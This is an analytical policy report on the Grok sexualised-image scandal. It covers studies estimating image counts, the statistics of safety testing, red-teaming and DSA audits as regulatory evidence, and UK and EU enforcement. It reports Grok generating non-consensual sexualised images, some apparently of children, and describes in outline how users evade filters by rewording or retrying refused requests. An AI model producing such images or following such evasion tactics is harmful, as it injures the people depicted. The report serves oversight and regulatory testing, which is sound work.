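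| Study | Images examined | What counted | Share of sample | Extrapolated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | A person in minimal attire | 53% | None |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | A sexualised image of anyone | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| CCDH | The same 20,000 | A sexualised image of a likely child | 0.5% | 23,338 |

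These shares are more consistent than they look. If 53% of Bouchaud's images showed people in minimal attire and 81% of those were women, about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's higher figure includes men and children, and its definition covers fully dressed people in sexual positions. The studies also cover different days, and the number of images rose sharply after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

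The extrapolated totals look more precise than they are. Each image in CCDH's sample represents about 231 images, so 101 images become an estimated 23,338. With a random sample of this size, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate into one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, which readers could easily mistake for a measured rate.

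Classification errors could matter more than chance for such a rare category. If an AI tool wrongly judged 1 in 200 of the sexualised adults in CCDH's sample to be children, that alone would produce about 64 false cases, more than half of the 101. People can remove many such errors by checking the flagged images, but they will find children whom the tool mistook for adults only if they also check the rest.

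The studies all counted pictures that Grok had posted, so they could not measure how often it refused requests to undress someone. If Grok received 100 such requests, refused 90 and posted 10 pictures, only the 10 would appear in the data. A share of 65% therefore describes what people saw from Grok's account, and the refusal rate could have been high or low.

The studies also do not establish how many people had consented. CCDH did not assess this, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users will have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people, but Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok suggests that many did not. About 95% of those posts were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post.

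### Does a sexualised image of a child mean an illegal one?

CCDH's figure of 23,000 is an estimate of sexualised images that probably show children, by its own definition, not a count of illegal images. Ofcom says the UK bans possessing images of under-18s that are "intimate or depict sexual activity". A picture of a 16-year-old in ordinary swimwear could meet CCDH's definition without meeting the legal one. Other pictures in the same category, such as one showing a child in a sexual position, could well be illegal.

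Vergnolle's figure for child sexual abuse images on X is this same estimate, but she treats it as a minimum and gives the images a legal classification. The true number of illegal images could be lower, because the definition is broad, or higher, because CCDH counted only what Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days.

The AI model classified someone as 18 or younger in 2% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images, a group that includes some adults. Most of these images were not sexualised. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Applying Bouchaud's rate to CCDH's total would give about 7,000 images instead of 23,000, but the comparison is rough because the dates and definitions differ.

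The report expressly avoids any legal assessment. Someone with legal authority to view the images would need to classify each one to turn either estimate into a number of offences. Even a much smaller number would be appalling. In one of Bouchaud's examples, a user asked Grok to put a little girl in a swimsuit. Some of the children in the images appeared to be under five.

### Testing Grok after the new restrictions

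After X announced its restrictions in January, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They prompted it to find out when it would make sexualised images of people without their consent. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

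This test included refusals, which the counts of public images did not, so it gives a failure rate for the prompts the reporters chose. The rate fell from 82% to 67% between rounds, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance and is not good evidence that Grok had improved. Grok still failed very often, even when reporters told it that the person in the picture had not consented.

The result also depended on which version of Grok people used. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters findings, reports that the public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualized images, but the chatbot still complied with requests. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) also shows that the share of the public account's images with people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January.

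A real improvement can look larger or smaller depending on which images a tester counts. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account had largely stopped putting women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A tester who counted only bikinis would report that the fix had worked and miss the other sexualised images of women that the account was still making.

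### Researchers' rights to data under the DSA

Grok's images were public, but researchers who want to collect such material at scale often need the platform's permission or its technical tools. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to get data from very large services.

Article 40(12) lets researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at nonprofits, obtain publicly accessible data to study systemic risks in the EU. Article 40(4) lets researchers whom a national regulator has vetted request a company's internal data to study these risks and whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The European Commission published detailed rules for Article 40(4) requests in July 2025.

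X had blocked a relevant study before the Grok scandal. Marsh explains in *Sexualized images on X* that the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch asked X for public data in June 2025 to build a system for detecting nudification tools on large platforms. X refused, claiming the group had not shown that its research was connected to systemic risks under the DSA. The group complained and got no answer. Its research concerned accounts that promoted such tools, not Grok, so the data might not have predicted what Grok would do. But it might have warned X and the Commission more clearly about the demand for sexualized images.

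In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million over researchers' access to data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the ruling means a platform cannot use high prices to restrict research, reject people because of where they work, or ban them by contract from scraping (collecting public data automatically).

X then promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to implement the plan, and an independent audit will follow. The EU's board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

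Researchers who get permission to use a platform's official research tools may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, used controlled accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around two elections, then looked for the same posts through these tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts that users had seen. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they broke the platform's rules. The tools also left out information such as AI labels.

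The same problem would seriously distort a study of an image generator. If X deleted the worst images before researchers could download them, Grok would appear safer than it had been. Bekavac and Palmieri recommend comparing official data with independently collected data, but X has promised only that its contract will not forbid scraping. X could still block scraping by technical means.

Private chatbots are harder to study because there is no public feed to sample. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's designation gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on its interface once the additional duties apply. Most conversations are not publicly accessible, so to learn how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, researchers would need either a sample of internal records under Article 40(4) or their own test accounts. AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to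 study whether Google's AI-written search summaries reduce visits to news sites.

Few people had reached that stage by spring. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. Some concerned AI features.

### What 300 clean prompts prove

An image generator that refuses all 300 harmful requests a tester sends might still fail quite often. If it fails at rate p, and each prompt is drawn independently and at random from the requests that matter, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ.

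If a service fails on 1% of prompts, the chance of it handling 300 prompts without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance is smaller at higher failure rates. A tester who sees no failures in 300 prompts can therefore rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For any test with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

| Prompts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per million such requests |
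|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At a million requests a day, a generator that passed the 300-prompt test could still produce up to 10,000 failures daily. This assumes that every request is of the kind tested. If only 1% of requests ask for something harmful, the maximum falls to about 100 failures a day. A failure rate is therefore incomplete unless the tester says what kind of request it applies to.

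Finding a rare failure takes a large test. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a tester who sends 10,000 has a 63% chance of seeing it, and needs to send about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the public sent a million such prompts a day, the failure would occur about 100 times daily.

A company can't use these numbers to excuse missing a common failure. If a model complies with half of all requests to undress people, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing it do so within five independent prompts. Reuters obtained 45 sexualised images from 55 prompts. Large samples matter mainly once a company has fixed the obvious problems and claims that the remaining ones are rare.

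### Why the real failure rate can be higher

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Sending 10 requests 30 times each gives 300 results, but much less information than 300 different requests, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between them. With 30 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 results give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Even if the test found no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

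Unrepresentative prompts cause a different error, which a larger sample can't fix. If 90% of harmful requests use blunt language, which the filter always catches, and 10% use indirect language, which it misses one time in five, the true failure rate is 2%. A tester who sends only blunt requests will find no failures, whether they send 300 prompts or 300,000.

A better design is to divide the prompts into groups by language, wording, type of image and apparent age of the person, and report the results for each group separately. This requires more prompts. If a tester splits 300 prompts evenly among 10 groups, each group has only 30, and a group with no failures in the test could still have a true failure rate of about 10%.

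Random prompts measure ordinary use, but users who are trying to defeat the safeguards can change a refused request and try again. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then tell others what worked, and a failure that was rare in the test may become common within hours. A regulator therefore also needs skilled testers who look for weaknesses.

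The answer can also depend on the user's location and type of account. X said it would block some images only in countries where they were illegal, so a test run in London might not show what happens in New York. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before X restricted the tool to subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. The Indian technology publication MediaNama, cited by Particle.news, found that X applied its limits inconsistently even among paying accounts. A careful tester would repeat the same prompts in several countries, using free, paid, adult and teenage accounts where each type exists.

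### When the model changes before the hearing

The public Grok account changed substantially within about two weeks, far faster than a regulator can decide a case. By the time of a hearing, X could truthfully show that Grok now refuses requests it used to fulfill.

If the service changes after a test, a failure found in that test still counts, provided the tester kept a good record. The record should include the exact request, the complete output, the time, the country, the type of account and any version number shown. A screen recording helps to show that nobody altered the result. The tester should also write down what counts as a failure before seeing the outputs, and have two people classify them separately.

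Checking whether a fix worked requires at least two rounds of testing, and small improvements take many prompts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent prompts in each round. Some of the second-round prompts should be new, because the company may have trained its filter to recognise the old ones. Others should be repeated from the first round, so that a difference in the prompts isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

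If X disputed a failure rate from Ofcom's February and March tests, Ofcom could compare it with X's logs, which may contain the true rate for real users. Repeating the tests would resolve the dispute only if X had kept the version Ofcom tested.

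## Red-teaming and independent audits as evidence

A company can test its own AI feature more thoroughly than an outsider can. It can start before launch, send far more prompts than a regulator with a few test accounts, and switch off one filter at a time to see what each one blocks. But the company decides what to test and how to describe the results, and it usually wants to launch. A regulator therefore has to judge how much a good result proves, even if the company paid someone else to check its work.

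### Ofcom's method for red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. Ofcom's fullest account of the method is Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper for which its staff interviewed experts, reviewed research and took part in real exercises. The main example is a fictional social network, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot and is worried about content on eating disorders. The test has four steps:

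1. The company assembles a team that includes an outside expert on eating disorders, defines the harm and agrees on what to test.
2. The team writes prompts from the viewpoint of different users, such as a child looking for exercise tips and a child who already has an eating disorder. A language model then produces variations, and the team enters 10,000 prompts into the chatbot.
3. Classifiers pick out the harmful responses. The team calculates the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced the harm. The fictional chatbot does worst on images and on prompts that ask it to play a role.
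4. The company adds filters aimed at those weaknesses and delays the launch until they are in place.

Ofcom estimated that the test would take 12 people a total of 143 working days, excluding the cost of computing and the new filters. That is very little work for a company the size of X, so cost would be a poor reason to skip the test.

The example ends without a second test, although Ofcom recommends one among its ten good practices. Ofcom says companies should define the harm clearly, set a failure rate above which they will consider the model unsafe, recruit a varied team and match its resources to the risk. They should test repeatedly, including before and after adding safeguards, and document and share the results. They should be ready to act on what they find, including by cancelling the launch if no safeguard is good enough. They should also use other kinds of evaluation and keep up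 with research.

Ofcom acknowledged the method's weaknesses. One interviewee said that people reviewing outputs often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours. Automated classifiers also make errors, and one developer's classifier had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content. Fixes can also fail. Ofcom cited research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that two leading chatbots produced as many false narratives as before, five months after their developers had reportedly strengthened the safeguards.

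### Whether the law requires red-teaming

The OSA does not mention red-teaming. Ofcom described its 2024 paper as "not formal guidance" and said it might recommend the practice in a future code. More than two years later, it does not appear to have done so. The latest changes to the codes went to Parliament on 16 November 2026, and Murray (2026), the responsible minister, listed the main ones in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*. They include detecting child abuse images that nobody has previously identified, matching terrorist material against databases and banning users who share child abuse content. These measures deal with content and users on a service, and none involves attacking a model before launch. The changes will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament does not object, according to Martin (2026) in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

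Ofcom accepts red-teaming as evidence, since its risk assessment guidance encourages product tests for new features. UK law does not require red-teaming, and the codes do not seem to recommend it, but it may be the best evidence available for an adequate assessment of an AI tool.

A company that adopts every applicable measure in the codes counts as complying with the related safety duties, even if it does no red-teaming. This protection does not cover the risk assessment that section 9 requires, so Ofcom could still find the assessment inadequate because the company had no evidence of how its model behaved. Test results can also help a company that departs from the codes. Figueiredo (2026) writes in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines* that such a company has to demonstrate that its alternative meets the same duties.

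Article 35(1)(d) of the DSA lists "testing and adapting" algorithmic systems among the measures a very large service may use to reduce its systemic risks. The company could choose other measures, but whatever it chooses must be effective, and a company that relies on a model's refusals will struggle to show that they work without testing them. The EU's AI Act separately requires the developers of some models to evaluate them.

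### Five questions for a red-team report

In an invented example, a social network sends a regulator a short report on its new image editor. Testers asked the editor 2,000 times to undress people in photographs, and it complied 30 times, an attack success rate of 1.5%. The company's limit was 2%. Engineers fixed all 30 failures and the company launched the editor. The regulator then asks five questions.

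| Question | Why it matters | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model did you test? | Any update can change how often a model refuses | The version of 3 November; a newer one launched on 1 December |
| Which safeguards were on? | A filter can block pictures that the model would otherwise produce | All of them, but engineers relaxed one filter before launch |
| Who chose the attacks? | People who build a filter may test only what they designed it to catch | The filter's designers wrote 40 requests in English, and a language model made 50 versions of each |
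| How did you score success? | A narrow definition hides failures | A classifier counted only full nudity |
| What did you fix and retest? | A fix may work only on the prompts that exposed the problem | Engineers blocked the wording of the 30 successful requests, then sent the same 30 again |

The first two answers show that the company did not test the product it launched. Its result might still be roughly right, but the company should repeat the test on the launched version, with the filters at their actual settings.

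The sample is also much smaller than it looks, because 50 versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 2,000 results are equivalent to about 78 independent ones. The true failure rate for this kind of request could then plausibly be as high as 7%. The test provides no evidence about requests in other languages.

The scoring may be an even bigger problem. The regulator could ask people to check a random 100 of the 1,970 results that the classifier passed. If six show someone in transparent clothes or underwear, the classifier probably missed about 118 in all. Adding the 30 it caught gives a failure rate of about 7.4%, more than three times the company's limit. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it would justify a full recount.

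The retest proves only that the editor now refuses those 30 sentences. To show that it had fixed the underlying weakness, the company would need to test new requests with the same aim, preferably written by people who had not seen the fix. These testers should also try several edits in a row, because a man determined to make a nude image of a colleague may well keep trying. One expert told Ofcom that companies are less likely to act on a failure that takes more than 20 exchanges to produce, because ordinary users don't behave like that, but this is a bad reason to ignore such a failure in an image editor.

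### No agreed pass mark

Even if the 1.5% were accurate, nobody has established whether it would be good enough. Ofcom tells companies to set a safety threshold but does not suggest a number, and in 2024 it found no industry standard for red-teaming. The company could have chosen its 2% threshold because it expected to pass.

If people asked the editor to undress someone 10,000 times a day, a 1.5% failure rate would produce 150 pictures daily. A better threshold would be based on the number of people the feature is likely to harm, so a large platform would need a much lower failure rate than a small one. The Tech Coalition, an industry body, also warns against relying on headline metrics in its guide *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*.

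Red-team results are hard to compare because every company writes its own prompts. A company can make its model look safer by choosing easier attacks. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving every company the same additional set of prompts. They would have to keep the prompts secret and replace them often, or developers could train their models to refuse those prompts and little else.

### Test results as evidence against the company

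Red-teaming can create the most damaging document in a case against a company. If the company finds a serious weakness and launches anyway, its report proves that it foresaw the harm. A competitor that launched an equally unsafe product without testing it has no such report. If regulators punish only the company that tested, lawyers will have a good reason to advise their clients not to test.

The competitor is still exposed because it has to explain how it assessed the risk without a product test. But Ofcom does not strictly require one, so the competitor can argue that its other evidence was sufficient. If the codes recommended red-teaming for high-risk AI features, that argument would be weaker, and there would be less advantage in not knowing what a test would find.

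Regulators can also improve the incentive through what they choose to punish. A failure that a company found and fixed before launch is good evidence of care, even if the report is unflattering. Ofcom should be much harder on a company that ignored the results or stopped testing once they became inconvenient. Without some assurance of this kind, companies that follow Ofcom's advice to share results as widely as possible take a legal risk for the public's benefit. Ofcom found that developers often choose not to disclose their results.

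### The DSA's yearly audit

The DSA supplements a company's own tests with independent audits. Article 37 requires every very large service to pay for one at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the DSA's due diligence obligations, including the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

Auditors need proven expertise in risk management and the technical competence for the work. They must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. Their fee can't depend on the result, and they can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years.

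The Commission set out the method in a delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules made under the DSA, which it published in 2024. Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. For each obligation the conclusion is one of three:

- "positive" if the company complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks used;
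- "negative" if it did not comply.

The overall opinion is a poor way to compare companies because one negative conclusion makes it negative, however well the company did on everything else. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in the second yearly round, 19 services received negative opinions, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. Yet KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, calculated in its *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) that only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before.

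Snapchat received the "positive with comments" opinion. Snap published the audit report in late 2025, around the time it was redoing its UK risk assessment to satisfy Ofcom. The two laws require different assessments, so the auditor's and Ofcom's judgements could both be correct, but a regulator should not treat a favourable audit as conclusive.

### What X's auditors examined

FTI Consulting completed X's first audit on 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). The audit was relatively critical. It gave X negative opinions on its duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35, while the Commission was already investigating X's compliance with both. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that giving opinions during an investigation broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did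 most early audits, were trying to establish.

X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, while most other companies kept their auditors. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. It covers 75 requirements, which break down as follows.

| Requirements | What BDO did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Tested X's compliance | Positive, or positive with comments |
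| 14 | Checked only the design of X's processes, because no relevant events had occurred | No test of whether the processes worked |
| 10 | Did not test, because the Commission was investigating them | No conclusion on compliance |

The ten untested requirements included Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. BDO said it could not design suitable tests because it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's proceedings. It gave X a negative overall opinion but said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments", so "negative" here means that BDO could not reach a conclusion, not that it found a breach.

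BDO's explanation is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the audit. An auditor can check whether a risk assessment covers all of a company's main features without knowing the Commission's case, and FTI had reached conclusions on the same articles while the Commission was investigating them. BDO's approach also leaves regulators with the least independent evidence in the areas where there is most reason to suspect a problem.

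It also means that BDO's audit cannot show whether X should have assessed Grok. X's third risk assessment, described in its *DSA Risk Assessment summary report* (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025, and Grok was free to all users for more than half of that period. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in any of X's reports. An auditor who tested compliance with Article 34 could have asked about this omission months before the scandal. FTI reached conclusions on Article 34, but it finished its audit before X made Grok free to everyone, so its report is not evidence about the image tool of December 2025.

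X's change of auditor illustrates an objection to letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. The ban on result-based fees does not stop a company from replacing a critical auditor. X may have had other reasons for the change, such as price, and nothing published proves that it wanted a gentler report. But an auditor that hopes to keep a client for ten years has a reason to be cautious in its criticism. Regulators can avoid this problem in important cases by appointing an expert themselves, as both laws allow. It would be even better if the Commission assigned auditors to companies every year, with the companies still paying.

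Even an independent audit goes out of date. BDO warned that digital services can change quickly and that a company's compliance may later deteriorate. The period its audit covered ended six months before the Grok scandal, and a developer could replace a model several times in that time. A yearly audit may be most useful if it checks whether the company retests every update and acts on the results, because evidence of a reliable process remains useful for longer than a failure rate for one version.

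### When the test is itself a crime

Sexual images of children are the harm that regulators most want companies to prevent, and the hardest to test for. The UK's ban on these images covers those made with AI, so a red-teamer who gets a model to produce one may have committed a crime, even if the purpose was to improve the filter. In 2024 Ofcom warned that attempting to make such material is also an offence.

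Companies have had to use indirect tests. Thorn, an organisation that develops child safety technology, suggests checking separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both can probably combine them. This shows what the model can do, but not how often the finished product would do it, because a filter may or may not block the combination.

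Testers face a similar problem with fake nudes of adults, because creating or requesting one without consent is now an offence, but they can avoid it by using photographs of people who have agreed to take part. This does not work for children, because their consent is irrelevant and the law also covers realistic images of children who do not exist.

In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the Lords, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) announced the government's answer, a set of amendments to give authorised testers a defence covering child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The UK Parliament enacted them as sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June. A minister can now make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can create illegal material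 of these kinds. The regulations may set conditions and fees for authorisation, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

In its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government said it planned to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds online child abuse images and works to remove them. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also intended to assemble experts to help prevent leaks and support researchers upset by the work.

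The government appears to have made no regulations by early December 2026, as with the power to regulate chatbots. Developers therefore still had no defence, and a company that directly tested for these images risked prosecution. However, the government's factsheet on the UK Parliament's Act indicates that the Protection of Children Act 1978 already contains defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies.

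The new defence will permit testing without requiring it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Baroness Kidron and three other members of the Lords proposed an amendment to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* that would have required providers of online services, including generative AI models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create child abuse images. If a provider regulated under the OSA found a risk, it would have had to report it to Ofcom within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it.

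The amendment is not in the final Act. It had an advantage over a voluntary system, because a company that has to assess the risk cannot protect itself by choosing not to look for it. But requiring every developer to test its model by generating the illegal images itself would be a bad approach, since many more people would then have them. Instead, a few authorised bodies could run these tests, and developers would have to submit their image models to one of them before release.

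## What counts as a breach, and what enforcement has achieved

A red-team result can show how often a model fails, but neither the OSA nor the DSA sets a failure rate above which a company is breaking the law. Both laws require proportionate precautions, so one illegal image from Grok does not by itself put X in breach. The regulator has to connect the image to something the company should have done and didn't. *Ofcom's enforcement powers under the Online Safety Act* explains that Ofcom generally cannot order X to delete a particular picture. It can only make X improve the way it handles such pictures.

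### What a regulator has to show

Ofcom first has to show that X made a significant change to its service, and that X either did no new risk assessment beforehand or did one that was not suitable and sufficient. If X had launched an image editor on 1 December and dated its assessment 10 January, those two dates would be most of the evidence Ofcom needed. A breach is harder to prove if X did an assessment beforehand but rated the risk too low, because Ofcom must show what evidence the company had or should have looked for.

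On prevention, Ofcom has to identify a precaution that X did not take and show that it would have been proportionate, given the risk and X's size. X's best defence may be the protection it gets from following Ofcom's codes of practice, which do not appear to recommend any measure for controlling what a generative model produces. The codes do recommend adequate staff and training for content moderation, as Ofcom noted when it opened the case. If X fell short on an applicable measure, it would lose this protection and have to defend its safeguards on their merits. Ofcom might have to rely on faults in X's risk assessment if X followed all the applicable measures.

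The duty of swift removal begins when X learns of illegal content, from a user's report or otherwise. To prove a breach, Ofcom has to show that X's systems were not designed to take such content down swiftly. The OSA sets no specific deadline, so Ofcom would need a sample of reports with the times when X received, reviewed and acted on each one. One forgotten report proves little, but a typical delay of a week would be strong evidence. X probably does not count as knowing about a picture just because its own software made it, since possibly nobody at the company has seen it.

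To find a breach over complaints, Ofcom has to show that people could not easily report illegal content, or that X had no proper procedure for acting on their complaints. A tester can gather much of this evidence by trying to report a fake nude without an X account, as the woman in the picture might have to.

Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that a company did not assess a systemic risk diligently or did not take adequate measures against it. Its preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements are an example. The Commission says that millions of these advertisements produced billions of impressions in the EU. It used them as evidence that particular precautions were missing, such as measures to detect fake accounts created to post scams in bulk, rather than treating each advertisement as a breach.

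### Three kinds of failure

Suppose an image editor receives 10,000 requests a day to undress somebody and blocks 9,999 of them. The company rated the risk as high, red-teamed the version it launched and deletes any picture that gets through within an hour of a report. A user then finds a wording that gets past the filter and posts 20 fake nudes of a colleague. She has suffered serious harm, but the company has probably not breached its duties, because it is hard to name a proportionate precaution it failed to take. Its position would be weaker if the same wording had already worked on a rival's product and the company had never tested it.

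Suppose the editor undresses people in 40% of attempts from its first day, and the company fixes it after a week of bad publicity. The fix does not undo the breach. Ofcom is investigating whether X "has failed" to comply as well as whether it is still failing, so the state of the service in December 2025 matters even if X has since repaired it. A company that launched this editor without testing it would find it very hard to defend its assessment. But if it had tested the editor properly and its monitoring caught a later, unforeseeable fault within hours, the quick fix would be evidence that its precautions worked.

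A company that knows about the failure and leaves it unfixed for commercial reasons is in the worst position. For example, testers might report a 30% failure rate before launch and engineers might propose a filter, but managers might reject it because the editor is selling subscriptions. Lost sales would be a poor excuse, because proportionality under section 10 depends especially on the risk assessment and the company's size and capacity. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* lists factors affecting a fine that would all count against this company: any gain it made, whether it took preventive steps, and whether it acted deliberately or recklessly, including whether senior managers knew.

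On the public evidence, Grok's failure looks most like the common kind that a company repairs under pressure, though the repair was incomplete. Vergnolle sees it as more deliberate, arguing that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports of internal documents that put the safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small is evidence of poor precautions, but does not prove that managers knew about this failure and chose not to fix it. X's launch approvals and test results would be much better evidence.

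### From evidence to a final decision in the UK

Ofcom has to follow a fixed procedure before it can penalise X:

1. It gathers evidence and decides whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X breached a duty.
2. If so, it sends X a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out its views and the evidence for them.
3. X has a period in which to respond.
4. If Ofcom still concludes that X breached its duties, it can issue a final "confirmation decision", which may include a fine and an order to put things right.

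Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This revenue is broadly what the provider earns worldwide from the regulated parts of its services. Ofcom may also hold another company in the same corporate group liable for the provider's breach, according to its *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance*. xAI, X's parent company, might therefore have to pay for X's failure to manage Grok on X, even though the OSA's illegal content duties did not cover standalone Grok's images.

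In the most serious cases of continuing breach, Ofcom can also ask a court to restrict a service's payments, advertising or UK access. The court can agree only if the restriction is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Blocking all of X because of one image tool would therefore be hard to justify if a narrower remedy could work.

### The October update

Ofcom's last substantial update on the Grok case came on 14 October 2026, after it had found a fault in X's age checks for pornography and X had fixed it. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. It stopped investigating whether X had met its duties on children's risk assessment and safety, and on reporting and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no findings on these duties and said it might return to them if new information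 appeared.

The investigation now concentrates on illegal content, including fake intimate images of adults and sexual images of children. Ofcom has set aside the duties that protect children from what they see on X, but the illegal content duties still cover sexual images that other people make of children with Grok.

Ofcom said on its case page that it was still gathering evidence and had not completed the first step of its procedure, which is to decide whether it has reasonable grounds to believe X breached any of the remaining duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) made a decision sound closer than it was by describing the case as entering a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom promised another update later in the year but does not appear to have published one by early December, almost 11 months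 after it opened the case.

### Unpaid fines and a request for faster powers

Ofcom has fined companies under the OSA fairly often but collected very little money. Ofcom's head of online safety reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, in a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies Ofcom fined were small and based abroad, and some had structured themselves to make enforcement difficult. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, partly because they tend to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue.

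Enforcement can also succeed by changing what a company does, whether or not it pays the fine. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September for having no age checks had introduced them by the time Ofcom announced the fine. For users, the age checks mattered more than whether the government received the money. But a company that expects never to pay has less reason to act before Ofcom contacts it.

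The bigger problem in a case like Grok is speed. To get an interim court order, Ofcom must show that a company is probably in breach and that the danger is too serious to wait for the end of the investigation. Griffiths told the Lords committee that this requires about as much evidence as a full order. He proposed several changes:

- Ofcom could apply for an interim order if it had grounds to suspect a breach and the case was urgent enough.
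- It could seek an order against a service that had stopped breaking the law but could easily start again.
- It could seek an order because a company had not paid its fine.
- The law would make clear that one order could extend to copies of a blocked site.

Because all of these would still go through a court, Griffiths also suggested letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action in urgent cases. This would have been the most useful power in January. Ofcom might have told X to stop letting users edit real people's photographs for a month while it investigated, which would have restricted far less speech than blocking X. But Ofcom would be restricting a service before proving a breach, so the power would need a high threshold for harm, a short time limit and a quick appeal. Griffiths accepted the need for limits and safeguards but did not specify them.

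### The EU's powers and the state of its Grok case

The Commission already has such a power under Article 70 of the DSA, which lets it impose interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. When it opened the Grok case in January, it warned that it might impose them if X did not make meaningful adjustments, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The Commission does not appear to have used the power against X since.

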